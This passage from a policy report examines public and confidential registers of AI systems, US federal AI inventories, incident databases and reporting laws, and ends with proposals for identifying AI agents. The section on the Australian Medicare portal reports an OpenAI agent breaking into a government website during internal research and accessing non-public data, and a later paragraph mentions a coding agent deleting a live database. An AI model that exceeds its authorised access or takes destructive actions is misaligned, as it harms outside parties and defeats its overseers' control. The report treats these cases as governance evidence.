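His administration later began its own review of advanced models under an executive order of June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not released the framework for the review, so the public did not know which models it covered. This is more secretive than either registry proposal, which would keep the files secret but make the rules public.

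In late September the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on a voluntary accord. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check them (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump published the accord online, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire their auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

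Congress has not replaced the lapsed reporting duty with a law. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Three larger bills were pending in early December, and they differ in how much the public would learn.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the most public disclosure, at least in the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Large developers would have to publish how they identify catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model and protect it from theft. They could make redactions but would have to justify them. They would also have to publish a transparency report with each new model, according to the blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

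Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the July bill would create a public federal registry of large frontier developers. Buyers could look up a company, but they might not be able to look up a particular model, which McKernon and colleagues' design would allow. Developers would have to tell at least the Commerce Department who owns them, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

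Under the bill, licensed private organisations would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks and send their reports to the Commerce Department through a secure channel. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The public would see a company's safety procedures but not the more sensitive, detailed assessments, a compromise that is more open than a simple lookup.

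The bill has a weakness that McKernon and colleagues foresaw. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it to cover a dangerous model that more efficient training had produced with less computing power. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her on the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If the law worked, people could assume that any covered model on sale had been approved, so they would learn more than they would from registration. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Officials would then have their own evidence and not have to rely on what developers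 filed.

Neither approach guarantees that the public will see the evidence. Hashim and colleagues summarise both bills briefly and mention no public register in either. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not apply until 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 even if it were enacted in January 2027.

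## The sceptics' case and the record of public registers so far

Supporters of public registers and of confidential ones both assume that organisations will fill in their entries properly and that somebody will act on them. Sceptics doubt this. Some think registers are too weak to restrain the governments that publish them, and others think broad reporting duties would burden companies and produce little of use. Public registers have now existed for several years, so both complaints can be checked against their record.

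### Registers as "ethics theater"

When Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote an editorial about what others could learn from them. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Cath and Jansen replied that the lesson was less encouraging than he thought.

According to Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen first showed that the two cities had listed "largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI" and left out sensitive ones, such as detecting welfare fraud and predictive policing. Apart from Amsterdam's model for finding illegal tourist rentals, the registers included little that might get a resident into trouble and nothing likely to cut off her income. Cath and Jansen regarded this selection as a political act, because whoever decides what to list also influences what the public argues about.

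*Dutch Comfort* also criticises the way registers present AI. It describes a wider effort to make AI seem normal by removing it from its context and its politics. In the childcare benefits case, for example, an entry for the risk model would have left out the pressure on officials to recover money.

Their last objection was that a city usually publishes an entry after it has made the most important choice, which is whether to use the system. Cath and Jansen warned against "romanticizing" such light-touch measures and called the result "ethics theater", meaning visible steps with little substance that make people think someone is in control. If they are right, a thin register could be worse than none, because a government could point to it to answer its critics.

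They had good reason to worry about welfare systems in particular. While they were writing, Rotterdam was still using a welfare model that ranked people partly on their clothing and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

### Disclosure duties that backfire

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. In the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he argues that a proposed federal database of AI threats would be cumbersome for developers and deployers, and would collect unnecessary information, if its requirements were too sweeping. He grants that disclosure mandates are well intentioned, but says that "sometimes they can backfire" and produce little that is useful.

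Thierer is open to some reporting, but would prefer "a more focused approach on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities". This would spare companies from documenting harmless products, and readers from searching through the documentation. But such an approach would do little for a benefit claimant who wants to know whether software picked out her file, because a wrong decision about one person's benefits would hardly count as a critical incident.

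He also warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to pass. Supporters of public registers would probably welcome such lawsuits, since they want people to be able to challenge systems that harm them.

Thierer was talking about a database of threats, but his reasoning applies to any broad duty to disclose. The registers that researchers have studied can test only the half of it that concerns whether the information is useful. They provide almost no evidence on companies' costs, because public bodies have to do the work. The European Commission's estimate of up to €100 per company covers only a brief filing about an exemption from the AI Act. A frontier developer's report on its safety tests would cost far more.

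Both kinds of sceptic expect registers to contain little useful information. Cath and Jansen also expect governments to keep the most harmful systems off the list, or to list them without changing anything.

### Three releases of the US inventories

The best evidence comes from the United States, because federal agencies have answered questions about many of the same systems more than once. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions and combines the agencies' answers into one file. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the inventory releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025. They liken each new release to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over.

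| Release | Entries | Fields | What agencies had to report about risk and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Nothing |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | Whether a use affects rights or safety and, if so, its testing, monitoring, appeals and human involvement |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | Whether a use is "high-impact" and, if so and deployed, its testing, monitoring, appeals and staff training |

Agencies had not kept the same identifiers from year to year, so the researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. They paired entries with identical titles, used software to suggest other likely pairs, and checked those by hand, which gave them 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. They compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so that they did not blame an agency for leaving out something OMB no longer asked for. They also closely read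 the entries for 171 deployed uses that agencies had said affected rights or safety, and for 110 borderline cases.

This method can show how agencies' accounts changed, but not whether the accounts were true. An agency may have tested a system thoroughly without reporting the tests, or reported a safeguard that its staff ignore. The researchers may also have missed some systems that agencies had given very different names.

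The number of entries in the American inventories grew fivefold in two years. Some of this growth probably reflects better reporting as well as more AI. The inventories include many contentious systems, such as a tool that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending, facial matching at airports and a model that assesses travellers. They do not fit the complaint that governments list only harmless software, though that was a fair criticism of the first city registers. The Dutch national register now lists more contentious systems too, including UWV's scans of benefit claims.

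### How systems left the high-scrutiny group

In 2024 an agency had to label a use of AI "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if officials relied on its output as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to critical services. In 2025 OMB merged the two labels into one, "high-impact". The hardest questions, including those on testing, monitoring and appeals, apply only to deployed high-impact uses.

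Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that had carried one of the old labels. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44 did not. Agencies moved 16 of the 44 into an in-between category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency says are not. This category requires a written justification. Agencies moved the other 28 to "not high-impact", a bigger change that requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

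Some of the 44 may have deserved the lower label, since an agency could have been overcautious in 2024 or changed how staff use the tool. But readers could rarely tell from the justifications. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restated the official definition, for all 32 of its entries in the in-between category. One of these was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product. The department described the product's outputs identically in both years but removed it from the rights-impacting group. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer.

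Two Justice Department agencies also classified the same tool differently. PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in the 2025 release. The Federal Bureau of Prisons listed it as not high-impact, and the Office of Justice Programs listed it as high-impact.

These findings support Cath and Jansen's view that decisions about what to disclose are political, although they do not prove that any agency changed a label to avoid questions. They also pose a problem for Thierer. Asking detailed questions only about high-impact uses is the kind of focused approach he favours, but it lets whoever applies the label avoid the questions. A duty to report only "critical" incidents would have the same weakness if companies decided which incidents were critical.

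### Blank and empty answers

In the 2025 release, 102 of the deployed high-impact entries (44.9%) had a blank field for potential impacts, perhaps the most important question on the form for these systems. However, 94 of the 102 came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The count also reflects only the files as they stood in April 2026, which Das and colleagues used. After a deadline that month, Veterans Affairs completed its answers on risk management for most of its uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require any.

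Many of the answers that agencies did give were no more informative than a blank. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that it would identify the potential impacts of a résumé-screening tool in a later assessment, although it was already using the tool. It was more candid about a model that assesses travellers, writing that the model could produce both false positives and false negatives and might disproportionately target certain types of traveller. But it did not explain who reviews the people the model flags. Agencies reported having established training for the staff who operate the system in only 18.1% of the high-impact entries.

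Some answers disappeared from one release to the next. In 2024 Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history. It also disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. A year later it left those fields blank, though nothing in the entry suggests that the system had changed. A patients' group that read only the latest release would not learn that the model had used race.

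Other agencies improved their disclosures in 2025. Among 548 uses that had to describe their data in both 2024 and 2025, 140 gained a description and 46 lost one. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the gains. In 2024 the department also left the question about personal information blank in every entry that required an answer, but in 2025 it left none blank. How much the public learned about a system depended more on which agency filed the entry than on what the system did.

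The shorter 2025 form lends some support to Thierer's view that asking for less can work better. In 2024, agencies skipped a question about who developed the system in about one in five of the entries that required an answer. After OMB reworded the options, they skipped it in under 3%. Yet some of the questions that OMB dropped had been informative. Answers to one showed that only 17.2% of the 2024 entries had complete documentation. Another asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement, which is one of the first things a person would want to know about a decision against her.

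OMB also moved common commercial products into a separate file, where agencies report only which general tasks they use them for. This saves them from writing an entry for each office that summarises documents with a chatbot. But 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in that file, and the public can't see what data they give it or who checks its output.

### Comparing registers across countries

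To see whether other countries do better, Das and Guha searched for national registers in June and July 2026 and added international catalogues of government AI projects, which gave them 8,368 records from 72 countries. They sorted the questions into the 23 fields described earlier, then measured how often each register included a field and how often organisations filled it in.

The United States had the broadest form, with 21 of the 23 fields, and the lowest average completion rate, at 54.9%. Argentina and Singapore achieved 100%, but Argentina's form had only five fields and Singapore's eight. A half-completed form with 21 fields still contains more than a full one with five, so the low American rate supports Thierer less than it first appears to. Completion rates also don't account for fields that a register leaves out. American agencies often leave the appeals field empty, for example,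 but no other register has such a field, so the missing information doesn't lower the other registers' rates.

Completion rates measure whether an organisation wrote anything, so a vague sentence counts as much as a precise one. Some systems appear in more than one source, so the 8,368 records are not a count of distinct systems. The comparison also leaves out city registers, including the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers that started the debate.

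In the same study, Das and Guha compared the national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, an independent catalogue of government projects in Europe, which gives a rough check on coverage. By then the Dutch register had 1,507 records, up from 109 at its launch, and the catalogue had 168 Dutch records. The researchers could confirm only nine systems that were in both. For Norway, they could confirm 48 of the catalogue's 65 records. The two sources may define AI differently or give the same project different names, so a low overlap does not mean that governments are hiding systems. It does suggest that nobody should treat a national register as a complete count.

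### Canada, Germany and the Dutch municipalities

Canada's register is newer and thinner than the American inventories. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues read all 409 entries, coded what departments wrote about data, staff, legal limits and uncertainty, and treated omissions as evidence. Departments use 86% of the systems internally, mostly to save time, but internal tools can still affect the public. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency uses a name-matching tool that draws on 28 banks of personal information and helps flag high-risk travellers and goods.

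About a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data. Others mentioned only "internal documents", without saying where they came from. Departments rarely described how they train staff to interpret a system's output or notice its mistakes. Some wrote about reliability and speed for error-prone tasks, such as checking identity documents.

These omissions are partly due to the form, which has no dedicated field for training or human review, so a department could fill in every field and still leave both out. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement, and other researchers might interpret some entries differently. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register, but readers cannot infer much from this because some of the others may not use AI and some may not have reported it.

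Germany has no federal register, but at least five government-backed initiatives publish information about AI systems. Peljto and colleagues audited the two main ones, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") and Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"). They turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for a German national register into a checklist and applied it to both platforms. The largest gaps were in training data documentation and risk assessments. Neither platform requires organisations to update their entries, and neither keeps earlier versions.

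This is a hard test, because neither platform works as a full transparency register. The audit shows that a country can have several public lists of AI systems and still lack one that would help a person contest a decision, but it cannot show how well a mandatory German register would work.

The Dutch evidence is the most direct because it includes the views of the registers' intended users. In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) concluded that public bodies disclose information selectively, and that watchdog groups and oversight authorities do not find the registers useful. Citing her work, Peljto and colleagues report that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

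This weakens the argument that registers can work through expert readers even if few people claiming benefits open them. But Cath and Jansen's argument and Thierer's both leave out the advantage Nieuwenhuizen did find, that filling in an entry may make officials more careful.

### The British record

Britain has a narrow disclosure duty and applies it fairly strictly. Think Digital Partners' *Government putting AI to work across its departments* (2024) reports that central government bodies must publish a record of a tool once they pilot it publicly or run it live. By mid-2026 there were 133 records, and Das and Guha found that almost every field in them was complete. The American pattern is the reverse, with many entries and many blank fields.

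Whether 133 is a good number depends on how many tools the duty covers, a figure the government has not published. In April 2025 a member of parliament asked which generative AI and language models the public sector was using. Feryal Clark, answering for the government, referred to the published records, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Public Sector* (2025). In January 2026 the government was asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. The technology minister Ian Murray replied that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" and that work was under way to make reporting more consistent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

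The government referred parliament to a register but could not say how much of its AI the register covered. That comes close to the false reassurance Cath and Jansen warned about. The missing total is not evidence that departments are breaking the rules, though, because many tools in use, such as software that summarises meetings, neither deal with the public nor influence decisions about people, and so need no record.

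### What happened after publication

Even a long and complete register would not satisfy the sceptics if nobody used it to change anything. The strongest evidence for registers would be a series of cases in which someone read an entry and then won a lawsuit or obtained a correction, an audit or the withdrawal of a system. The studies of the American, Canadian and German lists contain no clear example, but they examined what organisations had written, not what readers did with it, so such cases may exist.

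The Department of Homeland Security used a tool called Hurricane Score in managing individual cases. The department said that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. Das and colleagues compared the department's entries for the tool in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the department named false positives and bias as risks and said that people had a way to contest the outcome. In 2025, it mentioned only false positives, dropped country of origin from the list of personal characteristics the tool used, and said that the law ruled out an appeal. The department explained none of these changes.

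In July 2026 the department retired Hurricane Score along with three other uses. The published entries may have contributed by giving critics something to cite, or the department may have had its own reasons. Without an explanation, nobody can credit the inventory with the retirements. Having two public versions to compare did at least let readers see that the department had changed its account, which would otherwise have been much harder.

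The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also reviewed the American inventories. Its 2023 review, cited by Das and colleagues, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. The auditors were checking whether agencies had complied with the reporting rules, and could presumably have done so just as well if the inventories had been confidential.

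The best-documented corrections in the Netherlands began with a tip-off and with press reporting rather than with a public register. The tip-off prompted the regulator's questions about childcare benefits, and reporters exposed the faults in Rotterdam's model after obtaining its code and data.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of registers can accept most of this record and argue that if entries are thin because the rules are weak, governments should strengthen the rules. Das and colleagues want the American inventories to keep every earlier version of an entry visible. An agency that changed a system's risk label would have to name the office responsible and the evidence it considered. Agencies would have to mark each blank answer as late, no longer required or lawfully withheld. They would also have to state what evidence human reviewers see, how much time reviewers have and whether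 they can reject the system's output.

These proposals respond directly to the faults in the record. Under them, a reader could have asked the right office why LexisNexis Accurint lost its label, and could have found out that Veterans Affairs once listed race among the inputs to its care score. Several of the changes would also take little effort. Keeping old versions online, for example, requires no new work from the people who fill in the forms. This partly answers Thierer's worry about burdens, though agencies would have to put real effort into answering the questions about oversight.

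Other proposals concern which systems a register should include. The survey of EU registers that Peljto and colleagues cite also recommended central, compulsory registration, a role for civil society groups in defining the categories, and the inclusion of systems still in development. The proposal for a German register would leave those systems out to concentrate on the ones that already affect people. The survey's approach better answers Cath and Jansen's complaint that disclosure comes too late, but it would also fill the register with projects that never go live.

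Better questions achieve little if organisations can ignore them. Britain has one practical way to enforce publication. Publishing records is a policy requirement, not a legal one, but a team seeking money for a tool covered by the standard must first commit to publishing a record, according to Parallel Parliament. This puts some pressure on departments that would otherwise put off the paperwork. However, a team could make the commitment and still not publish, and a team that adds AI to an existing system without a new budget request may avoid the check.

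The American experience suggests that a deadline can work too, but that it can also encourage agencies to reclassify systems instead of answering questions about them. Veterans Affairs filled in most of its missing answers after April 2026, but it reclassified the remaining systems so that the questions no longer applied. Stricter enforcement would strengthen that incentive unless someone outside the agency reviewed the classifications.

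No one yet knows whether strict duties would produce a register that people use. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions, which found that no country had yet set comprehensive, court-enforceable disclosure standards for government AI. The disappointing results so far therefore come from voluntary schemes, internal government policies and laws that agencies could follow loosely. These results are a fair criticism of existing registers, but weaker evidence against the ones that defenders want to build.

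## Whether registration helps to trace incidents

A register whose entries contain little detail is a weak tool for holding officials to account, but it might still help an investigator find out how far a fault has spread. Tracing a fault requires only a few fields that identify each system, and it works even if the public never reads them.

To trace an incident, an investigator works back from the harmful event to the organisation that deployed the system, the version running at the time, and the underlying model. The investigator can then look for other services that use the same model and may have the same fault. Each step depends on a record connecting one item to the next. If the record of the model is missing, the investigator may still find out who was responsible for the first harm, but will struggle to warn anyone else.

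### One faulty model in fourteen services

The following example is invented. A developer sells a language model called Heron. Version 2.4 confuses days with months, so it reads 05/04 as 4 May when the writer meant 5 April. Fourteen organisations use this version. One is a city council, whose letter-writing tool gives a benefit claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal. She misses the real one and complains.

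The council finds that it was running release 3.1 of the tool, which the vendor had built on Heron 2.4. Suppose all fourteen organisations had to file register entries that identified the underlying model. An official could search for Heron 2.4 and have a list of contacts at the other thirteen organisations the same afternoon. Some of them might be unaffected, for example because their service never handles dates.

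Without a shared identifier, the official would start with the council's contract, which may name the vendor but not the model. The vendor might refuse to name its supplier, or might not know which version was running on the day. The developer could provide a customer list, but this would leave out organisations that got Heron through another company's product. If anyone can download the model, the developer may not have a list. The official might have to issue a general warning and hope that the affected organisations see it.

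The identifier also has to be precise, because a search for "Heron" alone could return hundreds of services on other versions. But an exact search for version 2.4 would miss an organisation that had adapted the model and renamed it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a proposal for reporting AI security incidents, includes one field for an identifier of the specific version and another for whether the model derives from an existing one.

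If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can fix a fault for every customer at once, without anyone needing a register. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a government discussion paper from July 2026, notes that the people operating a system often see an incident first, while its developer may be better placed to find the cause and fix it everywhere. A register is more useful when the developer is slow to act or when customers run their own copies. It also helps with harm that has already happened, since correcting Heron would not identify the other people who had missed deadlines.

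A regulator could run the same search on confidential entries, but only if the register connects models to their uses. Neither main kind of register does this well. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would list only models, though a government could ask buyers to file a model's identifier when they look it up. The American inventories list uses, but none of the 36 fields in the 2025 release is for the underlying model or its version. The closest fields are for the vendor's name and a broad category such as "generative AI".

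### Matching federal records by name

The American inventories also make it hard to follow a single use from one year to the next. In the 2025 release, 704 of the 3,611 entries (nearly one in five) had no identifier. The 2024 file had no identifier column at all, and the 2023 and 2025 formats differed. When Das and colleagues linked the three releases, they looked first for matching identifiers, but none of the links they accepted came from an identifier match.

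Where titles did not match, the researchers compared every possible pair within an agency and gave each a similarity score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

The bureau is the office within the agency that reported the use. An algorithm then selected the best set of one-to-one pairs, and one researcher reviewed those that scored at least 0.48 and had sufficiently similar titles or descriptions. Matching titles gave 1,162 links between 2024 and 2025. The researcher reviewed another 186 pairs and accepted 170.

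The review was necessary because the scores were not always reliable. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51, and the researcher accepted them as the same system. "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" and "NBS Virtual Assistant" scored higher, at 0.56, but the researcher could not decide whether they were the same system.

| Releases compared | Linked uses | Share of entries in the earliest release |
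|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 254 | 36% |
| 2024 and 2025 | 1,332 | 62% |
| 2023 and 2025 | 227 | 32% |
| All three | 150 | 21% |

The unlinked entries are not necessarily errors. An agency may have stopped using a system, merged it with another or given it an unrecognisable name, and a reader usually cannot tell which. Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, with explicit links between entries that agencies rename, merge, split or move. This would take little effort and would have spared the researchers most of the matching, but it would only connect successive entries for the same use. To find every agency running Heron 2.4, an official would still need a separate field for the model.

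### What incident databases record about the model

Tracing also depends on what the incident report records. Public incident databases collect accounts of harm involving AI, largely from the news. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026. It has fields for the alleged deployer and the system involved, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But a system's name is often not enough to identify the model, since one product may run on several models over its life.

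In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) tried to trace incidents in this database to the models behind them. They started with 135 incidents from January 2022 to March 2024 whose reports mentioned data. They dropped 23 because the reports did not name a system or model clearly enough, and 58 for other reasons, mostly because the same system had already come up. For 29 of the remaining 54 systems, they could not identify the underlying model even after searching the web for technical documents.

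If the 23 unnamed cases are included, the researchers could not identify a model in 52 of 77 cases, or about two-thirds. The successes involved some guesswork, because when a report did not name the model, the researchers looked for one that the company had released around the right time. That would not be good enough for a recall. They had most success with chatbots and image generators, and least with self-driving cars, facial recognition and recommendation systems. The sample is small and fairly old, and searching for the word "data" may have made it unrepresentative.

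Court records also often fail to identify the AI system involved. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society covered 114 American cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors known or suspected to have been caused by AI. Most did not specify the tool. Half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT, but the product name alone does not identify the model.

Researchers do not always need to know which model was involved in an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It linked each incident to the system's provider and deployer but not to the suppliers of components such as general-purpose models, and adding those suppliers did not change its results. For tracing, however, the supplier matters because it connects one failed service to the next.

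Better reporting forms would capture only some of the missing technical details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about these details is unavoidable. For example, reporters can't record a version number if the deployer doesn't disclose it. A register could supply the number later if its entries recorded which version each service ran and when.

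Knowing which version of a system was involved would still not explain why it failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. Investigators with legal powers can sometimes get this information. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) gives the example of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, after which regulators published detailed reports on how the system worked. Most incidents in the database have no such reports.

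### The medical device precedent

The FDA already links a public register to incident reports for medical devices. A 2013 rule requires manufacturers to put a unique device identifier on most devices. The first part of the identifier gives the manufacturer and the model or version, and the second gives production details, such as a lot or serial number. Manufacturers file the first part in a public database, with a description of the device. A separate public database holds reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and the reporting form has a space for the identifier.

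With the identifier, an analyst can group reports about the same device even if hospitals describe it differently. A manufacturer can limit a recall to one faulty batch, and a hospital that scans identifiers into its patient records can identify the patients who received a device from that batch. The equivalent for Heron would be finding the 13 other services and then the people who had received letters from them.

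Many incidents go unreported, and people who file reports often leave out the identifier or get it wrong. The FDA also warns that nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone, because they do not show how many people used the device without trouble. The public database does not list which hospitals and patients have each device. That information exists only if hospitals record it, so a register of AI models would not help to find the 13 services unless their operators also recorded which model they used.

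Unlike most devices, such as a hip implant, an AI system can change after it is deployed, because a developer can replace the model overnight without the deployer doing anything. The deployer would therefore need to log the version each time it used the system, or at least each time the version changed.

### Who has to report an incident, and how fast

Several governments now require companies to report serious AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main legal definitions and gives the reporting deadlines for California and for high-risk systems in the EU.

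| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to the national market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
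| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers to the European AI Office | Without undue delay |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says that California's law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

California defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also has to report harm from a catastrophic risk. It has to report an incident that caused no harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition. The EU's definition is broader. It includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory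 benefits system that California's would not. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, it leaves out near misses.

Under these laws, regulators learn more about incidents than other customers do. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 its emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined details. A company could not tell from such a summary that it was using the model that had failed. In the EU, reports also go to authorities, not the public. However, the deployer of a high-risk system must inform the provider before reporting a serious incident to the authority, which gives the provider a chance to check whether its other customers are affected.

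A legal duty also does not guarantee that companies will report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada observes that companies have a strong reason to stay silent, because a report can expose them to lawsuits and regulatory action. Aviation deals with this through a voluntary, confidential scheme that protects those who file reports against most liability. A similar scheme for AI might collect more reports, but injured people would find it harder to use them in court.

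Someone also has to notice an incident before anyone can trace it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A register with an up-to-date contact for each system would give people who notice an incident somewhere to report it. This benefit is modest, but it does not require publishing detailed technical information.

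### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

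OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

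In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

A register of deployed systems would have had no entry for this agent, because OpenAI was still using it internally and without the usual safeguards on its public models. McKernon and colleagues' registry could have missed it too if the underlying model was unreleased. Even a complete entry would not have helped Services Australia in June, when it did not know there was anything to look up.

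A reporting deadline would have made more difference. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Yet the existing laws would probably not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the breach does not seem to have caused the kind of serious harm or disruption covered by the EU's definition. Those laws also require companies to notify authorities in California, New York or the EU, not the foreign agency that was attacked.

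A register could have shortened the last stage of the delay. If governments had kept a list of incident contacts for each public body, OpenAI could have reached the right security team directly. That might have saved several of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office, but none of the 83 days between the breach and the email.

### Proposals to register and identify agents

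Services Australia might have discovered the breach sooner if the agent's web traffic had identified it as OpenAI's. Agents that work together are also hard to trace, because one may pass a task to another company's agent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes early industry work on detailed activity logs and on identity credentials that a website could check when an agent connects, but considers neither approach mature. The department asked the public about tracking agents in a consultation that closed on 23 September (*Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026).

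A credential would link a particular action to a particular agent, and a register entry would identify who is responsible for that agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. It proposes an independent registry in which every agent is tied to at least one identifiable person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against its legal authority while the agent worked, and the responsible party could withdraw that authority.

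Parts of this proposal are more ambitious than tracing requires. Courts can already hold a business liable for its software, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada notes that Canadian cases suggest the same applies to AI. A person harmed by an agent mainly needs to know whom to sue, and a much simpler register could provide that information. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing among the open questions.

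Deciding what counts as one agent is also difficult. A company may start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening, so a register with an entry for each copy would be useless within a day. Registering the responsible company and the type of agent would be more practical, with the company's logs recording which copy did what. If an agent acts for a private individual, a permanent public identifier could let websites track that person across services, so the link between the identifier and the person would probably have to stay confidential.

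So far, researchers have had more success in identifying agents' failures than in identifying the agents themselves. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 602 candidate reports of agent-related events and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records. Each has a permanent number that nobody can reassign, a supporting quotation and source, and an explicit mark for any fact that the source does not establish. The registry separates actual harm, such as a coding agent's reported deletion of a company's live database in July 2025, from flaws that researchers have only demonstrated.

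These numbers let investigators in different places confirm that they are discussing the same event, but they do not link it to other deployments of the same agent. To make that link, an incident record would also need an identifier from a register of models or agents. Kumar and colleagues also caution that their records cannot be used to calculate how often agents fail, because the records come only from public disclosures and there is no count of the agents in use. A register could provide part of that count if deployers had to report how widely they used each agent.

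The remaining difficulty is compliance. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents to their systems, which would give law-abiding companies a good reason to register. But the agent in the Medicare case got in through a flaw in the website, so it needed no account or password. To make such an agent identifiable, its developer would have to label its traffic at a point the agent can't control, such as the network that connects it to the internet.

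## Whether a public entry helps people game or attack a system

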